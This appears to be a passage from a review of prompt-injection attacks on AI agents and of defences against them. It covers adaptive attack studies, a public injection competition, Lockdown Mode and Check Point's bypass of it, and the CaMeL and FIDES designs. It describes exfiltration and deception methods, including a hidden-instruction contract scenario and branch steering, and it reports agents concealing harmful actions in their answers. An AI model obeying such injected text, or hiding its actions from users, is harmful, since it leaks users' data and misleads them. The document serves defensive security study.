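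Such opponents would probably do better. Dingeto and Leeney chose a small classifier because their attacks share surface features, such as audit-log labels and certain kinds of web domain. An attacker who learns that these features trigger the filter can leave them out. Aim's researchers had already got EchoLeak past Microsoft's filter by addressing the email's instructions to the employee instead of the assistant.

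The filter also classifies each tool result without the user's request. When the researchers added the request to its input, it at first seemed to classify every text correctly. But when they paired harmless results with requests from attack scenarios, it flagged 80% of them. It had learned to recognise requests from attack scenarios instead of checking whether the result fitted the request. After they corrected the training data, the filter made no use of the request. A line about where to send summaries may be an attack in a customer's note but a genuine rule in a company manual, and a filter given only that line cannot always distinguish them.

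### Defences that fail when the attacker adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. For most of them, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

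The researchers adapted known attack methods to each defence. An automated attacker proposed several texts, scored how the protected system responded to them, and revised the most promising texts. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

Two of the defences change how a developer arranges the model's context. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model is less likely to lose track of it. Attack success rates were as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks, but rose above 95% for both defences with the adaptive search. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's. Repeating the user's request does not help against this, because the agent is still trying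 to fulfil the request.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, for some methods, access to the model's internals. They argue that a defence is not secure if a day's work on rented hardware can defeat it. That standard is right for protecting valuable data, but their results do not show what an ordinary criminal would achieve with a few emails.

A defence can weaken under adaptive attack and still be useful. Bhagwatkar and colleagues at ServiceNow and several Canadian research institutions had a second language model rewrite each tool result to remove suspicious instructions. On the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks, this cut the attack success rate from 58% to zero. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83% to 74%.

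The researchers then attacked their own defence on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Deceptive texts written in advance succeeded in 12.5% of cases. Adding attacks from a model that revised them over ten rounds, using feedback from the defence, raised the total to 30%. A rival defence that searched for injections and deleted them failed in 75.5% of cases. Thirty per cent is well above the original result of zero and too high for an agent that can make payments, but an attacker would have to work hard to reach it.

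Attacks have continued to improve. The attack in *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had an average success rate of 61% on seven models, compared with 33% and 30% for two earlier adaptive methods.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether this still matters for the newest models in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). They report that less than 1% of the attacks collected in a large public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. However, people developed those attacks against other models, and nobody revised them for the new ones.

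The researchers therefore built an attacker from several teams of agents, each starting with its own strategy. The agents try injections, post notes on a shared board and look up the other teams' best results. An injection earns part of its score if it makes the target call the right tool and the rest if the details of the call are also right, so the agents can tell when they are getting closer.

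The attacker's goals were harmless. In one of the 100 scenarios, a user books a tutoring session, and the attacker uses injected text to try to make the agent record some health measurements. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals because a model that follows instructions from a web page may still refuse a dangerous action. Their test measures only whether the model follows such instructions, so it doesn't show how often the same attacks would make a model transfer money, which it might refuse for other reasons.

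The strongest attackers succeeded against even the most resistant models, and every model became easier to attack as the attacking agents became more capable. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the other open-weight models, which a company can download and run on its own servers, resisted poorly. The researchers tested Gemini without the protections that Google adds outside the model, so Google's finished products may do better.

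### Checks on the action instead of the text

Rewording an injection is less useful to an attacker if the defence doesn't analyse its text. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that help run computer networks, using three models small enough for a company to host itself. Tickets, alerts and logs contained instructions to change the network's configuration, often with a false claim that a manager had approved the change.

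Without a defence, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack cases. Various warnings in the prompt reduced this to between 18% and 26%. A second model that reviewed each proposed action without seeing the attacker's text reduced it to 10%. An allowlist that excluded the configuration tool reduced it to 5%, but also blocked every legitimate change.

The best defence looked up each proposed change in a separate record of approvals. It allowed the change only if the tool, the device, the exact new configuration and the time all matched an approved request. It blocked all 240 attacks and allowed every approved change. Writing "approved" in a ticket doesn't help an attacker, because it doesn't change the record. But this defence works only if the company keeps such a record and the attacker can't alter it, and few companies keep one for emails or calendar entries.

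In LivePI, Zhao and colleagues also added rules on tool calls and a filter for suspicious phrases. With both in place, none of the attacks on the agent running GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded. During ordinary work, the rules sent eight of 899 tool calls to a person for approval and blocked one. The researchers had written seven of the rules for the resources their attacks targeted, such as the cryptocurrency wallet, so the result is weak evidence of how the defenses would handle attacks they had not anticipated.

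### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to inject instructions into commercial models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one with $40,000 in prizes. AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute sponsored it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

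Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most attacks counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. Harmful actions were therefore more common than successful attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro took a harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer showed no sign of it in roughly half of those.

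Participants knew more than most real attackers would. They saw the conversation up to the point where the agent read their text, and they knew which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn to influence the agent.

Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of working attacks. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten other models rarely worked on Opus, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, did. A company that tests its assistant only with texts that fooled weaker models may therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

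Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has also launched a three-week public contest against agents as companies deploy them. Reflection, which developed the Beam model and is one of the contest's sponsors, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. Testing complete products matters because it covers the filters, approval prompts and other protections that a test of the model alone leaves out.

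### What a low rate per attempt means

If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

At a rate of 1%, 100 attempts succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$.

| Rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
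| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a developer reduces the success rate of injected instructions from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker has to send ten times as many emails on average to succeed, but the attack is still practical because sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing.

Even a test without a single success cannot establish that the rate is zero. With no successes in $n$ independent trials, a standard upper limit for the true rate is

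$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For the 240 attacks in NetInjectBench, this gives 1.58%, the figure that Shayoni and colleagues report. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Their result deserves more confidence than the same perfect score from a filter, because the defence compares each action with a record the attacker cannot change.

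Repeated attempts are rarely independent, because some targets are much harder than others and repeating a failed attack on a hard one achieves little. Dingeto and Leeney measured this on 96 scenarios with Claude Haiku 4.5. A single attack text sent once worked in 55.2% of them. Sending the same text three times worked in 68.8%, compared with the $1 - 0.448^3 \approx 91\%$ expected if the attempts had been independent.

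In general, if target $i$ gives in with probability $p_i$ and the average over $m$ targets is $\bar p$, then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^n.$$

In the extreme case, injections always succeed against 1% of targets and never against the rest. A hundred attempts on one randomly chosen target then have a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, rather than the 63% expected if attempts were independent.

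When Dingeto and Leeney's attacker rewrote its text after each failure, it succeeded within three attempts in 77.1% of the scenarios, about eight percentage points more than when it repeated the same text. The difference could be chance in a sample of this size, but it is consistent with the much larger improvements in the other studies of adaptive attacks.

An attacker can also reuse a text that has worked. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, the attacks succeeded at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models, although new attempts on those models had succeeded far less often. Someone with their own account for a product can therefore test hundreds of texts there and send the victim only one that worked, with a chance of success closer to one in two than one in 200.

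A locked-down environment gives some protection because an outsider cannot watch how a company's internal assistant responds, and may not know its instructions or connectors. Attackers can still rehearse on the same commercial model, but the injected text may fail in the real setting, and they may never learn why. The adaptive studies mostly gave their attackers this feedback, so their success rates are too high for an attacker who lacks it. The protection disappears if the attacker is an employee or customer who can also use the assistant.

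### Attempts and damage outside research

These tests measure how models respond to attacks, not how often anyone attacks real users. Dingeto and Leeney say their scenarios are based on documented "real-world incidents", but those they cite include EchoLeak, which Microsoft said nobody had exploited, and a demonstration of data theft through Copilot at the 2024 Black Hat security conference. Such cases show that real products were vulnerable, but not that criminals exploited them.

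People outside security research plant instructions for AI systems too. Microsoft found them in companies' "Summarize with AI" buttons. Kurakin and colleagues mention that some researchers put instructions in their papers asking AI reviewers for a favourable verdict, a practice that has received press attention. In both cases the people who planted the instructions stood to gain, but planting an instruction does not by itself cause damage.

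Damage is harder to find than attempts, because planted text stays on the page while a successful attack may leave an ordinary-looking answer. In Gray Swan's competition, about a quarter of the attacks that made Claude Opus 4.5 take a harmful action also met the conditions for the final answer, including concealment. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, about half did. The lack of known victims in the product demonstrations is therefore only weak evidence that there were none. A company checking its own assistant has to compare the logged actions with employees' requests, which is slow because an agent may make dozens of tool calls for a single request.

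## ChatGPT Lockdown Mode: what switching features off prevents

Even the most resistant models follow some injected instructions, so a vendor that wants to prevent data theft can remove the model's means of sending data out. OpenAI does this in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it launched the mode on 13 February for organisations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On 4 June it began extending the mode to personal accounts and to Business accounts that companies set up themselves. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection* confirms that free accounts are included.

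In a large organisation, an administrator creates a role that includes Lockdown Mode and assigns people to it. If another role grants them a feature that the mode restricts, the restriction still applies. People with personal accounts turn the mode on in their security settings and can turn it off for a single chat.

### The outbound channels it removes

The table is based on the current text of OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*. OpenAI explains its reasoning in detail only for browsing, and the other entries in the last column follow from how each feature works.

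| Feature | What changes | Outbound channel removed |
|---|---|---|
| Live browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages | Requests that a website's owner can see |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not display images or fetch them from the web | Image requests to an attacker's address, as in EchoLeak |
| Deep Research | Off | Requests for the pages it opens, as in ShadowLeak |
| Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT operates websites for the user | Off | Forms it submits and messages it posts |
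| Canvas, an editor for text and code | Users cannot give the code network access | Requests that the code makes |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot fetch files for analysis | The download request, whose address can contain data |
| Live connectors | Depends on the type of account | Queries to outside services and entries written there |

The change to browsing also stops data from leaking through ChatGPT's choice of which link to open, since OpenAI says no live request leaves its network. But the change means search results may be old or missing.

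Users can still upload files and images for ChatGPT to work on. Mint's *Why OpenAI is disabling ChatGPT web access to fight prompt injection attacks* reported in June that image generation is also disabled, but the help page lists it as available.

### A blocked operation and a refusal

An injected instruction leads to theft only if the model attempts to send the data and the software carries out the attempt. Let $q_j$ be the probability that the model attempts to use channel $j$, and let $g_j$ be 1 if that channel is open and 0 if it is closed. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of them gets data out is

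$$P = 1 - \prod_j (1 - q_j g_j).$$

Training a model to refuse lowers $q_j$, but an attacker can raise it again with better text or keep trying. Lockdown Mode sets $g_j$ to 0 for the channels it closes, so they add nothing to $P$ even if the injected text gets the model to try to send the data.

OpenAI calls such restrictions deterministic, meaning the software blocks the operation every time, regardless of what the model outputs. It turned some features off entirely because it could not offer "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety" for them. However, the guarantee covers only the channels OpenAI has identified, so a single overlooked open channel is enough to keep $P$ above zero.

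Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the mode because its restrictions do not depend on an AI system that an attacker could also mislead. He added that the mode's existence implies ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI's treatment of Deep Research supports him. In January 2026, the company said that its index of public addresses already protected page visits in Deep Research. Just over two weeks later, it introduced Lockdown Mode for people with sensitive data and turned Deep Research off in that mode, so it evidently did not think the index guaranteed protection.

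### A poisoned contract, with the mode off and on

Suppose a purchasing manager uploads a supplier's draft contract and asks ChatGPT to summarise it. Earlier in the chat, she mentioned that her company would pay up to £480,000. The supplier has hidden two instructions in the file. The first tells ChatGPT to reveal her company's limit by opening pages on the supplier's website, which has ten pages, each standing for a digit. The second tells it to report that her company may cancel at any time without charge, although the contract charges a year's fees for cancelling.

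With the mode off, ChatGPT might follow both instructions. OpenAI's check on addresses would make it hard to put the figure into an invented address, but the ten pages could be ordinary public pages that the check accepts. Six visits would then give the supplier all six digits.

With the mode on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of those pages, so the supplier's server receives no requests, and the theft through browsing fails even if ChatGPT follows the first instruction. But the mode doesn't block the second instruction. The manager may still receive the false summary and sign the contract, and the supplier would profit without learning anything about her company.

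OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that a malicious instruction in an uploaded file can still cause an incorrect answer. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* notes that a malicious instruction in a cached web page can also influence the model. The cached copy contains whatever the page's author wrote, including any hidden text.

The manager could ask ChatGPT which clause covers cancellation and read that clause herself. This takes a minute and would expose the lie. It would not help if the summary left out a penalty, because she would not know to ask about it.

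The hidden text cannot turn off Lockdown Mode itself, but it could also make ChatGPT tell her that the mode prevents a full review and that she should turn it off for this chat. If she did, ChatGPT would regain live browsing with the supplier's instructions still in its context. Organisations that assign the mode through a role are better protected against this, since a workspace owner has to remove someone from the role to restore their access.

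### Apps that administrators can keep

Since launching Lockdown Mode, OpenAI has changed how it describes the mode's effect on connected apps. In February, only organisations could use the mode, and their administrators chose which apps and actions remained available, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026). When OpenAI opened the mode to personal accounts in June, it listed live connectors among the features the mode limits or turns off.

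According to the current help page, Lockdown Mode on personal and self-serve Business accounts blocks live access to outside services and writing through apps wherever these conflict with its protections. It also disables ChatGPT's personal finance feature and shopping agents on these accounts. In workspaces with an administrator, the mode does not automatically disable every app. A free personal account can therefore be more tightly restricted than an executive's account at a large company if the company's administrator has left many apps on.

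OpenAI ranks the risks for administrators. It advises against using untrusted apps, even for reading, presumably because an app's operator can see the queries it receives. It also advises against letting ChatGPT write through a trusted app unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. By this standard, ChatGPT should not be able to open a pull request in a public GitHub project. A shared calendar or ticket system is harder to judge, because the attacker may be a colleague or a customer with an account.

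OpenAI ranks three other uses as medium risk:

- reading from trusted apps, which can supply an attacker with something worth stealing
- writing where only trusted people can see the result
- searching an index of company documents prepared in advance, which avoids some live requests to the outside service but can still expose sensitive information

The ranking has no low-risk category. It also covers only data theft, so an action such as changing a supplier's bank details can rank well and still be dangerous.

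### How Check Point got around the mode

Check Point, the security company that had found the name-lookup leak in ChatGPT's code sandbox, also tested Lockdown Mode. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes how Check Point's researchers got data out through a feature that is not on OpenAI's list of restrictions.

When ChatGPT writes a web page, it can show a preview inside the conversation. Web pages can contain programs, so OpenAI ran the preview in a browser sandbox, which blocked its access to the user's login data and required the user's consent before the preview contacted outside servers. OpenAI also modified the function that opens new windows so that ChatGPT would intercept any attempt by the preview to open one.

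The modification covered only the preview page. A web page can contain a frame, which is a second page displayed inside the first, and a frame has its own copy of the window-opening function. Check Point's researchers put a frame in the preview and used its copy to open a window. The browser could still have blocked the window, but the sandbox's permissions allowed new windows and let them run outside the sandbox. The window could then contact the researchers' server.

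The victim had to use a custom GPT the attacker had built, according to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*. In ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop app, the window opened without a click, and the victim's messages went to the attacker's server with no sign on the screen. The attacker could also use the window to show a fake ChatGPT update containing malware, though the victim would have to click to download it. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* mentions access to a user's "entire chat history" in its headline, but the article does not support that claim.

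OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026 by removing the two permissions, and Check Point confirmed that its method no longer worked. The Hacker News names no real victims. Check Point advises companies to look beyond the model to the software around it. That advice suits its business, but the test supports it, because the barrier that failed was ordinary code.

Deterministic restrictions and model refusals fail differently. A model that refuses 99% of the time will occasionally comply, and nobody can predict which text will make it do so. The preview's window restriction had a specific gap that anyone who found it could use until OpenAI removed the permissions, which closed that route completely without retraining the model.

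OpenAI could also turn previews off in Lockdown Mode. Users would then have to save a page and open it in their own browser, a small inconvenience for most people but a larger one for web designers. A week before Check Point's disclosure, the company Parameter Labs described a separate flaw in the same component, through which a malicious shared chat could take over the account of someone who opened it. Two such flaws are a good reason to turn previews off for Lockdown Mode users, who have already given up Deep Research.

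The code sandbox presents a similar problem, because ChatGPT can still analyse uploaded files in Lockdown Mode and name lookups are not on OpenAI's list. The leak that Check Point Research found in the sandbox stayed open until 20 February, a week after the mode launched, so the first users may have been exposed. OpenAI warns that data could still leave through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or newly discovered techniques.

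### Who should accept the cost

At launch, OpenAI said that Lockdown Mode was intended for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people did not need it. Willison quotes OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who considers the loss of features worthwhile for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle.

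How much users lose in Lockdown Mode depends on their work. A lawyer who reviews uploaded contracts can do most of that work without live browsing or Agent Mode. Someone who compares suppliers' current prices would lose nearly everything that makes ChatGPT useful for the task. One compromise is to leave the mode on and turn it off only for chats that contain nothing private. An attacker would then have few ways to get data out of the private chats and little to steal from those with live web access.

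Lockdown Mode does not change how memory works, so memory can carry information between protected and unprotected chats. ChatGPT may recall a fact from a protected chat in an unprotected one, where injected text could make it send the fact out. An instruction that an attacker plants in memory could also take effect once the user turns the mode off. People who use Lockdown Mode for only some chats therefore have reason to turn memory off too, although ChatGPT will then no longer remember their preferences.

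OpenAI's description of the audience also seems too narrow. A payroll clerk may handle more sensitive data than an executive, and the patient in Check Point's doctor GPT demonstration was an ordinary user with laboratory results. People like that wouldn't look for the setting unless they already knew about prompt injection, and even among users of GitHub's MCP server, few turn on the read-only mode. An administrator can assign Lockdown Mode to everyone who handles sensitive records, but personal users have to find it themselves.

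OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels on the same day as Lockdown Mode, for users who keep the riskier features. The labels appear beside certain features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the programming agent Codex, such as the Codex setting that gives the agent internet access. Each label explains what changes when the user turns the feature on, what the risks are and when using it is appropriate.

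The labels inform a decision but do not block anything. Users see them when choosing a setting, not at every action, so they are less likely than approval prompts to become a nuisance. But a developer who reads the label and turns on internet access gets no further help from it when an injected instruction arrives later. Lockdown Mode does not help either, because it leaves Codex's network access unchanged. The developer has to rely on Codex's own settings, which can limit access to chosen domains and types of request, though approved domains still have their usual weakness.

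OpenAI plans to remove a feature's label once it decides that new protections have made the feature safe enough for general use. It does not say how low the attack success rate would have to be.

After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added an option that keeps outside communications out of some of Copilot's answers. This can prevent false summaries as well as data theft. It would not have helped the purchasing manager, because she uploaded the supplier's contract to ask about it.

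## CaMeL and information-flow control: limiting what untrusted text can influence

Lockdown Mode protects data by switching features off. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) instead proposes keeping an agent's tools and controlling which text can influence how the agent uses them. The proposed system, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), builds on a design Willison published in 2023, in which one model plans and a separate model without tools reads untrusted text.

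### From a request to a checked email

Suppose an employee tells her AI assistant to send the meeting notes to the address in Bob's file. CaMeL divides this task between two models and an interpreter, a conventional program that runs code. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on a later system of the same kind, describes how the parts interact.

The first model, the planner, sees the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python before the system opens either document. A simplified version for this request might be:

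```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
bob     = read_file("Bob")
address = extract("Bob's email address", bob)
send_email(to=address, body=notes)
```

The interpreter runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the two documents and stores them as `notes` and `bob` without showing them to the planner. For the third line, it passes Bob's file to the second model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter tags each value with its source, which for `address` is Bob's file. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function in ordinary code that checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or blocks the call.

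In Zhao and colleagues' notation, an ordinary agent chooses every step from a context that includes the outsider's text, $C_{\text{env},t}$. CaMeL's planner writes the whole program $p$ from the other parts:

$$p = \Pi(C_{\text{sys-dev}},\ C_{\text{user}}).$$

### What injected text can still change

Suppose an outsider has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward the employee's inbox. The program sends one email and has no step that opens the inbox, so Bob receives the line as part of the notes. If the program had used the second model to write a summary, that model might have followed the instruction, but it could only have returned text. Rewording the instruction would not help the attacker, because it never reaches the planner.

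A false address is harder to stop. If the outsider can edit Bob's file, they can replace his address with their own. The second model then returns that address, and the program sends the notes there, taking only actions the employee requested. The fake audit-log entry in AgentRedBench exploited the same gap.

CaMeL's protection in this case depends on the policy:

| Policy on recipients | Attacker's address | Bob's real address |
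|---|---|---|
| The address must come from the user or a trusted source | Blocked | Also blocked, if outsiders can edit Bob's file |
| The recipient must already have permission to read the notes | Blocked, unless the attacker has that permission | Allowed, if Bob has it |
| The address must belong to the company | Blocked, unless the attacker is a colleague | Allowed, if Bob is an employee |

The second policy is probably the most useful, because companies already keep lists of who may open a document. It still fails if the employee wants to send the notes to Bob precisely because he can't open them.

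Untrusted text can also influence a choice already in the program. If the employee had asked the assistant to email Bob the notes only if he missed the meeting, a false attendance list could trigger the email. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). The attacker can select among the planned steps but cannot add one.

### The rule behind the policy

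CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a technique that computer scientists developed decades before language models. The software labels every piece of data and works out the label of anything derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses one label for trust and another for confidentiality.

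| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | The company's published opening hours: may determine an action and go to anyone | An internal price list: may determine an action but go only to permitted readers |
| **Untrusted** | A stranger's web page: may go to anyone but not determine an action | A customer's email: may go only to permitted readers and not determine an action |

Data derived from several sources is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and private if any is private. Labels can also list who may read the data and who could have written it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The summary's list of possible writers includes everyone who could write to either document, because any of them could have influenced the summary.

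Suppose an agent wants to call tool $f$ with inputs $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and the people in $R$ will be able to see the result. For an action that matters and sends data out, the strict rule allows the call only if

$$f, a_1, \dots, a_n \text{ are all trusted} \quad\text{and}\quad R \subseteq \bigcap_{i=1}^{n} \text{readers}(a_i).$$

The first condition prevents untrusted text from causing the action or supplying its details, and the second limits what the action can disclose, whatever caused it. A developer can relax the first condition for particular inputs. For example, an assistant that emails summaries of web pages needs a trusted recipient, but the summary can be untrusted.

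### FIDES plans one step at a time

CaMeL's planner has to write its program before it learns anything from the documents. The planner in FIDES works in a loop like an ordinary agent and can read trusted results as it goes. When a tool returns data that would make the planner's context untrusted, the software stores the data and shows the planner only a name for it. The planner can pass that name to another tool, which receives the data, so the planner can forward three emails without reading them.

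The planner can also have a second model, which has no tools, read the hidden data and return an answer in a fixed format. In one example from Costa and colleagues, a user wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The second model returns yes or no, and the planner reads only that answer. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the meeting details, and the planner passes them to the calendar tool without reading them.

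A malicious email could produce a fake event, but the planner would never see an instruction to do anything else. The yes-or-no answer is still untrusted, so the policy needs an exception for it. Costa and colleagues consider this reasonable because a single bit is unlikely to carry an injection. The planner could instead give the second model a list of permitted tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding the email. A choice from $N$ tasks gives an attacker at most $\log_2 N$ bits of influence.

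If the planner needs the full text, it can open the hidden data. Its context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks actions that require a trusted context.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo contains 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and Slack. The table shows results from three evaluations. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they quoted its published figures beside their own test of an unprotected agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival defence, reports a new run of CaMeL's released code, adapted to the test. The FIDES figures are averages across the four settings from Costa and colleagues' May 2025 tests.

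| Evaluation | Tasks completed without defence | Tasks completed with defence | Successful attacks without defence | Successful attacks with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with GPT-4o, published figures | 83.0% | 53.6% | 57.7% | 0% |
| CaMeL, rerun in *SecureClaw* | – | 29.9% | – | 0 of 629 |
| FIDES with GPT-4o | 84.3% | 50.0% | 152 | 0 |

Both defences stopped every attack, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. CaMeL did worst in the rerun, completing 29 of the 97 tasks to SecureClaw's 59. The researchers who did the rerun had an interest in that comparison, and adapting CaMeL's code may have reduced its score. Settings also affect the results, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policies halves the number of banking tasks it completes.

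Some of this loss comes from the models' limitations. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, mainly because o1 was better at working with hidden data. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar trend on professional tasks shared among several agents. Running CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

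The zeros in the table are more convincing than the same result from a filter, because an injection can't reach CaMeL's planner, however it is worded. But AgentDojo hardly tests CaMeL's policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues turned the policies off, and an extended version of CaMeL still stopped all 949 attacks on each of the five models. Keeping untrusted text from the planner was enough to stop these attacks, so the result is weak evidence that CaMeL would stop attacks that supply a false address.

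GPT-5.5 also resisted all 949 attacks with no defence. On this test, CaMeL would only have reduced the number of tasks it completed. Such a model is still worth protecting because people who keep revising their attacks get through, as they did with every model in Gray Swan's competition.

### What the designs guarantee

CaMeL guarantees that the agent carries out only the steps in a program written from trusted text, and that every tool call complies with its policy. FIDES guarantees that every call complies with its policy, given the labels on the data. Neither design guarantees that a permitted action is correct or that an answer is true.

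These guarantees rest on assumptions that earlier attacks have broken:

- The user's request is trustworthy. In the Reprompt attack, an outsider wrote the request and put it in a link.
- The tool descriptions are trustworthy. Invariant put its instructions for Cursor in a description, where CaMeL's planner would have read them.
- The labels are correct. If a company marks a supplier's document as its own, the policy treats the supplier's text as trusted.
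- Every action passes through the check. Lasso's installation script in NemoClaw contacted GitHub directly, without a tool call from the model.

Costa and colleagues also point out that a model can misunderstand a user or make an unnecessary tool call even when all its data is trusted. A policy can block the resulting action only if that action breaks a rule.

### Tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads

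Some requests can't be written as a complete program in advance. An agent asked to complete today's items on a to-do list has to read the list to find out what to do. Costa and colleagues classified about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks as dependent on data in this way, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks most of these on purpose, because an agent that follows instructions in a file could also follow injected ones.

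A developer can recover some of these tasks by listing the possible actions beforehand. For example, an assistant could choose between paying a bill, querying it and setting it aside, while the policy limits payments to known suppliers. It still couldn't handle a to-do item nobody had anticipated, so the user would have to request it directly.

Planning without seeing the data is especially hard for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the planner can't know which windows or error messages will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged about five tool calls and four branches, while one version for computer use averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches.

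More branches give an attacker more paths to choose from. A program with $b$ yes-or-no choices and no loops has at most $2^b$ paths, which is 16 for four choices and about a trillion for 40. Most may be harmless, but nobody can review a trillion of them.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a system called COBRA to limit this. During planning, a model that has seen only trusted text sets which websites and tools each branch may use and restricts the values it may send. COBRA checks outgoing requests against these limits, so an attacker can still select a branch but can't make it exceed them. COBRA also writes five plans for each task and merges them, because one plan may overlook a situation that appears on the screen. This makes the agent more reliable but adds at least five model calls before the agent starts work.

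### Who writes the labels and policies

Both designs need someone to decide which data is trustworthy and which actions matter. Bhagwatkar and colleagues object to the burden of building CaMeL's interpreter and writing policies for each field. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out of their tests, partly because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary.

Costa and colleagues needed only three general policies for AgentDojo, but they labelled the data knowing which fields the test's attacks used, and marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The safe choice is to distrust every field an outsider could fill in, but this makes the agent less useful, and missing even one field leaves a gap.

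Existing records can supply some of the labels. A document's sharing settings show who may read it, and mail servers can verify a sender's domain. Verifying the domain doesn't establish who wrote all of an email's text, because a colleague's genuine email may quote a stranger.

*APEX* also objects that labels can get lost when a model rewrites the data they belong to. FIDES avoids this by giving a model's output the labels of everything the model read. That is safe but often too strict, because a summary that draws only on public pages still counts as private if the model also had a private email in its context. Instead of using labels, APEX converts the user's request into a list of permitted actions and acceptable sources for their details, then checks each action against the list. Developers have to register each tool once but don't write a policy for every task. If the model that interprets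 the request makes a mistake, APEX can permit the wrong action.

### What a person can usefully approve

When a policy blocks a call, the system can ask the user to decide. In the example of Bob's file, the employee would see the address and could reject it. But she asked the assistant to look up the address, perhaps because she doesn't know it, and an attacker can choose one that looks plausible. The confirmation prompt would be more useful if it also showed who last edited Bob's file and whether she had written to this address before.

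People are better at checking details they already know, such as the amount they meant to pay or how many people they meant to write to. They check less carefully when approval requests are frequent, which Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. They add that an attacker can deceive the approver.

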